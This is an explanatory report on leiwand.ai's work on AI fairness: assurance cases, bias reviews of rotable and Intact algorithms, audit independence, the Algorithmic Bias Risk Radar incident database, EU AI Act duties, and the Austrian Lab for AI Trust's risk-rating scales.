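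The unplanned evidence is the best sign that the method was worth the effort, because it gave rotable requirements missing from the company's own plans. Hauer gives no figures on whether trainees got fairer schedules. His part in the project ended after the team checked the evidence. Rotable planned to revise the case every three months, at least until it could supply all the evidence. The details are confidential, so the thesis shows only the outline of the diagram.

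### Lessons from three development teams

Reisinger and Wazir report on work with three development teams, though the original plan had five use cases. They recommend agreeing with a client at the very start on the definition of fairness, the metrics, the system's components, the risks that a technical test can address, who might run each test, and what data and resources it needs. Many fairness tests require data on people's sex or origin. A firm that has never recorded this data must collect it before running the tests, and collecting it may raise privacy problems.

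The client organisations differed in how well they could handle data. Fairness testing calls for techniques such as the ablation study, in which developers remove one part of a model to see what changes. Some companies can find it hard to learn how to run such tests, or even how to check the quality of their data. Reisinger and Wazir recommend using a published data science ethics checklist repeatedly during development, partly because it helps show how experienced a team is. They also want senior managers and developers to agree on who is responsible for what.

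The use cases came from small companies, start-ups, and cultural or non-profit organisations. Reisinger and Wazir could not work with larger, more established organisations, although FFG counts one large company among the eight partners. They expect such organisations to have better data management but perhaps other problems. A large bank might have several departments and outside suppliers working on a single system, and it is unclear how well a process built around small meetings would work there. The paper gives no measurements of bias before and after the work with any of the three teams.

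### Who decides what counts as fair

An assurance case cannot settle which values count. The method did not dictate the 20 per cent limit in the auditor example, and another team could have chosen 5 per cent or ignored travel altogether and produced an equally orderly case. Hauer concedes that the process leads to no unique result and does not solve the problem of defining ethical values in a measurable and widely accepted way. In his view, it still produces a well-documented argument for when, and under which assumptions, a system is "ethical enough" to use. Because the assumptions are explicit, anyone who disagrees can challenge them.

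The reply is good if critics can read the argument, but in rotable's case they can read very little of it. Hauer published the seven aspects, so a trainee could dispute those, but not the 70 sub-claims under them. Hauer also cites psychological research that found that people who must justify themselves to a known audience tailor what they tell it, and may defend past decisions instead of improving them. A company writing an assurance case for an important customer could easily do both.

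Hauer suggests that several teams publish assurance cases for the same contested task, such as setting credit limits or predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and improve their own by borrowing from the others. Companies could then start from the strongest public version. This would help with the secrecy because outsiders would know what a good case should contain, even if companies kept their test results private.

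### Keeping the evidence up to date

Rotable plans to revise its case every three months, but the software could change between revisions. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London have tried to shorten that gap. Katell, Polo and colleagues (2024) presented a fairness assurance tool for the whole life of a system, because most approaches concentrated on statistical measures. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) then automated part of the work in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*. People from several disciplines still define the goals and claims, much as in fAIr by design. Software then continuously gathers evidence from test results and from documents that many developers already keep, such as "model cards", which describe a model's purpose, performance and limits.

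They demonstrated this with FinBERT, a language model that classifies the tone of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Its reported accuracy was 88 per cent on the original data, but they measured only 57 per cent on Indian news. Three fairness metrics still showed no significant gap between groups. The model also classified a gloomy report on European car sales as positive, and replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the result. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues took this as a problem of reliability, not fairness, which a team that collected only fairness metrics would have missed.

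Continuous collection suits evidence that a computer can measure, such as accuracy or waiting times. It is less useful for judging whether planners take a trainee's wishes seriously. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues acknowledge that writing the case still takes expertise, and they tested their method by working through an example themselves. The rotable trial was less automated, but it involved a real product and a company that had to deal with the consequences.

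### The reviews of rotable and Intact

leiwand.ai also lists a separate review of rotable's algorithm, for which it had access to the code and data. It searched the code for possible sources of bias and examined the choices that the developers had made. The algorithm was a closed-form formula, which means that people had written down the calculation and the system did not learn it from data. Whether to call that AI is debatable, but a formula can still put a group at a disadvantage.

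Suppose a formula gives scarce posts to whoever has completed the most months of training. After two years, a full-time trainee is credited with 24 months and a half-time trainee with 12, so the half-time trainee ranks lower. If more women than men train part-time, the rule disadvantages women without mentioning sex. A reviewer can find this by reading the code, but code reveals less when a system learns from data, because the system's behaviour then also depends on the data.

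leiwand.ai tested an Intact algorithm for bias in food safety audits. Intact sells software for audits and certification, and uses algorithms to find anomalies, or results that do not fit the usual pattern. The trade publication The Auditor reports that IFS, which owns a food safety standard, adopted an Intact product to help with decisions on certification and standards. For the test, leiwand.ai used the open-source version of the algorithm and data that it describes as representative of Intact's use case. It does not mention access to Intact's own code or customer records, so the test is better evidence about the underlying algorithm than about the finished product.

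Anomaly detection also risks bias, because members of a small group may look unusual only because there are few of them. If a system flags the 50 most unusual of 1,000 food producers, and 30 of those are among the 100 smallest, it has flagged 30 per cent of the small producers and about 2 per cent of the rest. Small producers might have more problems, or they might keep their records differently. The second case would be bias but probably not discrimination, since a firm's size is not a protected characteristic. leiwand.ai does not say which groups it compared. It gives no findings for either review in *AI Tech & Solutions*, so readers can't tell whether it found a problem or whether the clients changed anything.

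### How independent are the reviews?

An audit checks a system against stated requirements, and its value to outsiders depends on who carries it out. Hauer uses the categories of ISO 19011, an international guideline on auditing. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or pays somebody else to do it. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent body does so, such as a certification company or a government agency.

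leiwand.ai's two reviews most resemble first-party audits, because it carried them out for the firms that make the software. Both firms had also been partners of Wazir and winnovation in fAIr by design, and rotable had built its assurance case with them. People who helped to decide what fairness means for a product are not in the best position to notice that they left something out. Hauer considers first-party audits useful for quality control, not least because they can take place before release. He thinks they do less to convince outsiders, since the company has both a reason and the opportunity to make the results look good.

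The usual assurance is a certificate from an accredited body, one that a national authority has officially recognised as competent. When Hauer completed his thesis in 2024, no such certificates existed for AI decision systems because the necessary standards were still in development. Software is also hard to certify because a certificate covers only the version the auditors examined, while developers often update their products and some systems continue to learn in use.

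leiwand.ai's closeness to its clients does get it access that outsiders often lack. In 2020 Hauer and colleagues looked into complaints from followers of a German regional television station, who said that Facebook's news feed showed them mainly the station's reports on accidents and crime. Facebook did not answer a request for access, so the researchers tried out a test with 30 fake accounts that followed only the station. Within ten days Facebook had banned all but one of them. The data they had collected by then showed that no two accounts received the same selection of posts on the same day, but there was too little of it to say anything about the complaints.

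## What tools has the company developed to spot AI risks early?

leiwand.ai's main tool of its own is the Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar (ABRRA), which it designed to warn of likely bias before anyone tests a system in detail. The company worked on it with TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, and the two have finished a database of past cases of AI bias. leiwand.ai announced the tool itself for 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had released, tested or sold it.

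The company has also helped develop a simpler scheme for rating AI applications. This scheme is also called a Risk Radar, and its developers already use and teach it. In 2025, according to *Newsroom*, leiwand.ai belonged to a consortium developing an AI assistant to help companies comply with EU sustainability-reporting rules.

### How ABRRA would work

An AI incident is a recorded case in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. ABRRA is based on the idea that systems with similar purposes and data tend to fail in similar ways, so past incidents can indicate the risks of a new system. It produces a pre-assessment, which is an estimate of likely bias risks made before detailed testing. A developer could use this estimate to decide what to test first, and a buyer could use it to decide what to ask the supplier.

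*Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar*, the project record published by its funder, FFG, describes a plan for experts to label incidents involving bias and collect them in an English-language database. Social scientists would contribute what they know about discrimination in each field. Data scientists would write software that uses a knowledge graph, statistics and machine learning, including large language models, to find similarities and patterns.

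The methods' usual strengths suggest a task for each, though FFG doesn't assign them. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "this system ranked job applicants" and "it learned from past decisions". It could connect a hiring tool with a university admissions tool because both learned from past decisions, a link that a search for "hiring" would miss. Statistics can show whether a pattern is stronger than expected by chance. A language model can read long news reports and suggest labels for the experts to check.

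The plan listed the main development risks: poor data quality, incomplete data, and results with bias or hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). A tool for finding bias can easily be biased itself. If most of the incidents in its data involve women, it may keep recommending tests for sex bias and rarely recommend one for disability bias.

### A hiring system, as an illustration

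Suppose an employer wants to buy software that ranks applicants for IT jobs and was trained on past hiring decisions. The steps below follow the plan, but the details and numbers are invented.

An adviser describes the system to ABRRA, including its purpose, data, the people it affects and how easily a recruiter can overrule it. ABRRA then looks for similar incidents. It should find Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *AI-enabled decision support systems* for alleged gender bias. It might also find cases like those on leiwand.ai's project page, *The Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar*. In one, an AI system was more likely to propose men than women to recruiters for IT jobs. In another, women mostly received recommendations for part-time work in nursing or cleaning.

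Suppose ABRRA finds 40 similar incidents, of which 24 involve bias based on sex, 10 on age and 6 on disability. The adviser can use these as a list of things to check, starting with sex. The 60 per cent share for sex is not the probability that the new system is biased against women, because the database contains only failures and cannot show how many similar systems worked well. The adviser might ask the supplier for selection rates for men and women, then test the system with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. The results could later serve as evidence in an assurance case.

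### What the project delivered

The partners planned for 24 months, but the project ran for 18, from June 2024 to November 2025. They aimed to build a prototype of the pre-assessment software. According to the final summary, the project produced a new database of AI bias incidents as the basis for an early-warning tool, and this database made pre-assessments possible. The summary does not mention a working prototype, a knowledge graph or a language model. It is only three sentences long and may leave things out, but it suggests that the partners finished the database and not the tool.

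FFG's records conflict on whether the project is over. One, dated 31 May 2026, lists it as completed. Another, dated 25 August 2026, still lists it as ongoing and has no final summary. Both give the same end date in November 2025, so the second is probably a duplicate that nobody updated.

According to the summary, the database meets the highest standards for data quality and for agreement between labellers, which is how often different experts give an incident the same label. FFG publishes no figure for this, and raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two experts each label 70 of 100 incidents as sex discrimination. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 58, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If they actually agree on 80, a common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

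(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The experts have therefore covered only about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The size of the database is also unknown. leiwand.ai had promised "thousands of AI Incidents", which would be a lot if all of them concerned bias. *AI for All* (2024) examined 551 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and found that 189 concerned diversity and inclusion. The public database's numbering had passed 1,370 by 2026. At the same share, it would contain roughly 470 such incidents, so leiwand.ai would need many other sources to reach thousands.

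### What incident databases miss

Incident databases over-represent whatever the press notices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its AI incident monitor from news articles, so a case that no journalist covered cannot appear in it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla's and Facebook's systems appeared most often in the AI Incident Database, with 39 and 36 incidents, about 6 per cent each. Their products have a great many users, but journalists also watch these companies far more closely than they watch a small supplier of personnel software.

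The same paper warns that the political leanings, gender or country of submitters and reviewers may distort a database, and that different people classify the same kind of harm differently. It recommends regular audits. ABRRA's expert labellers could help reduce inconsistent classification, but they cannot label incidents that nobody reported.

Bias in hiring is particularly easy to miss, since rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked everyone else. If 100 employers used biased hiring software and each case had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability that none would become public is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A search that finds no incidents is therefore weak evidence that a type of system is safe, and weaker still if the type is new. ABRRA would need to distinguish "no similar incidents found" from "low risk".

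### Is it the first of its kind?

leiwand.ai says ABRRA will be "the first of its kind". Collecting incidents to prevent new ones is certainly not a new idea. The AI Incident Database dates from 2020, when its founding paper appeared under the title *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). The OECD's monitor, which also aims to reveal patterns of risk, listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. It casts a wide net, though, and one entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats.

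Other projects have also done more than collect incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies incidents by type of risk, scores the harm in ten categories and lets users filter the results to look for patterns. *AI for All* had already sorted incidents by the characteristic involved, and found that race was the most common in both databases it studied. The closest parallel to ABRRA may be a case study by Anastassia Kornilova, Sean McGregor and others, published on the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, about matching incidents to use cases for governance work.

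ABRRA would add something narrower than the slogan suggests. It would focus on bias, draw on social scientists' knowledge of each field, and list the likely bias risks of a planned system from its description. That combination could be new as a commercial product, but leiwand.ai first has to bring it to market.

### The AI Act duties behind it

leiwand.ai wants ABRRA to support the risk assessments that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and above all the fundamental rights impact assessment. In this assessment, certain organisations must examine how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before they start using it. The 2024 text, which is available in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), limits the duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness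 or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

A city government that used AI to rank job applicants would have to carry out the assessment. An ordinary private employer using the same software would not, although hiring software is high-risk and other duties apply to it. The employer in the illustration would therefore use ABRRA for other reasons, such as checking what its supplier had done about bias. Even where the assessment is compulsory, ABRRA could supply only part of it, because the organisation must also describe its own processes for using the system, and records of failures elsewhere do not contain that information.

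The duty does not apply yet. leiwand.ai's project page, in its 2025 version, told public bodies, banks and insurers that they were obliged to carry out these assessments "from now on". That was premature, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The fundamental rights impact assessment belongs here.
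- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendment extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This should help firms that want to test for bias but hesitate to collect data on people's origin or health. The postponement gives leiwand.ai more time to finish ABRRA, but customers have less reason to buy it soon.

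### The Austrian Lab for AI Trust

The AI Trust Monitor is the same project as the Austrian Lab for AI Trust (ALAIT), which Leimüller represented at the FFG workshop in March 2026. FFG's *Austrian Lab for AI Trust* uses both names. Winnovation leads the project, which runs from September 2024 to February 2027, with leiwand.ai, TU Wien and the news agency APA as partners. They assess AI technologies, publish the results in short dossiers and discuss them with the professions that use AI. For health care, ALAIT brought together 22 participants, including representatives of health institutions and technology experts.

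People use ALAIT's Risk Radar to rate an application rather than to search past incidents. One five-point scale covers the risk that comes from the context, and another covers the system's technical autonomy, or how far it acts without people.

| Level | Risk from the context | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal: no effect on users or decisions | None: people make all the decisions |
| 2 | Limited: deals with users but makes no high-risk decisions | Low: makes suggestions that people approve |
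| 3 | Medium: affects society more than particular individuals | Medium: does some tasks alone, and people step in for exceptions |
| 4 | High: works in a high-risk field under the AI Act, or affects individuals directly | High: runs largely alone, but users can override it |
| 5 | Extreme: works in a high-risk field without meeting the rules on transparency and data quality | Full: needs little or no human intervention |

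The overall risk rises with both ratings. In September 2026 the lab offered companies, charities and public bodies an online workshop on the method. It advertised the workshop in the Austrian Lab for AI Trust's *KI aktiv gestalten oder beherrscht werden?* (2026) ("Shape AI or be ruled by it?").

The Austrian Lab for AI Trust's 2026 dossier *AI-Based Offensive Speech Detection in Social Media* applies the scales to a technology that Wazir had studied for the EU Fundamental Rights Agency. It rates autonomy at 3 to 4, because moderators usually look only at unclear cases and complaints. It rates the context at 3, which makes the overall risk medium to high. The dossier also warns that detectors often flag harmless posts by marginalised groups, much as Wazir's consortium found when it tested sentences about Muslims.

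ALAIT's context rating of 3 is debatable. ALAIT chose it because a faulty detector generally puts nobody in immediate physical danger, but it accepts that errors can seriously affect people's rights, including freedom of expression. Someone whose harmless post is removed is affected directly, which points to level 4 by ALAIT's own criteria. The advice on supervision is also loose. ALAIT recommends at least a "human-in-the-loop", which on its scale means people approve each action, yet it gives random checks by moderators as an example. With random checks, a platform could review one post in a thousand and leave the rest to the software.

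The hiring system in the illustration would probably get a 2 for autonomy, since a recruiter makes the final choice. Its context rating would be 4 or 5, depending on whether it met the AI Act's rules on transparency and data quality, which a buyer may not know before an audit. From these ratings, the employer would know to be careful, but not whether to test first for bias by sex, age or disability. They would need something like ABRRA to decide that.
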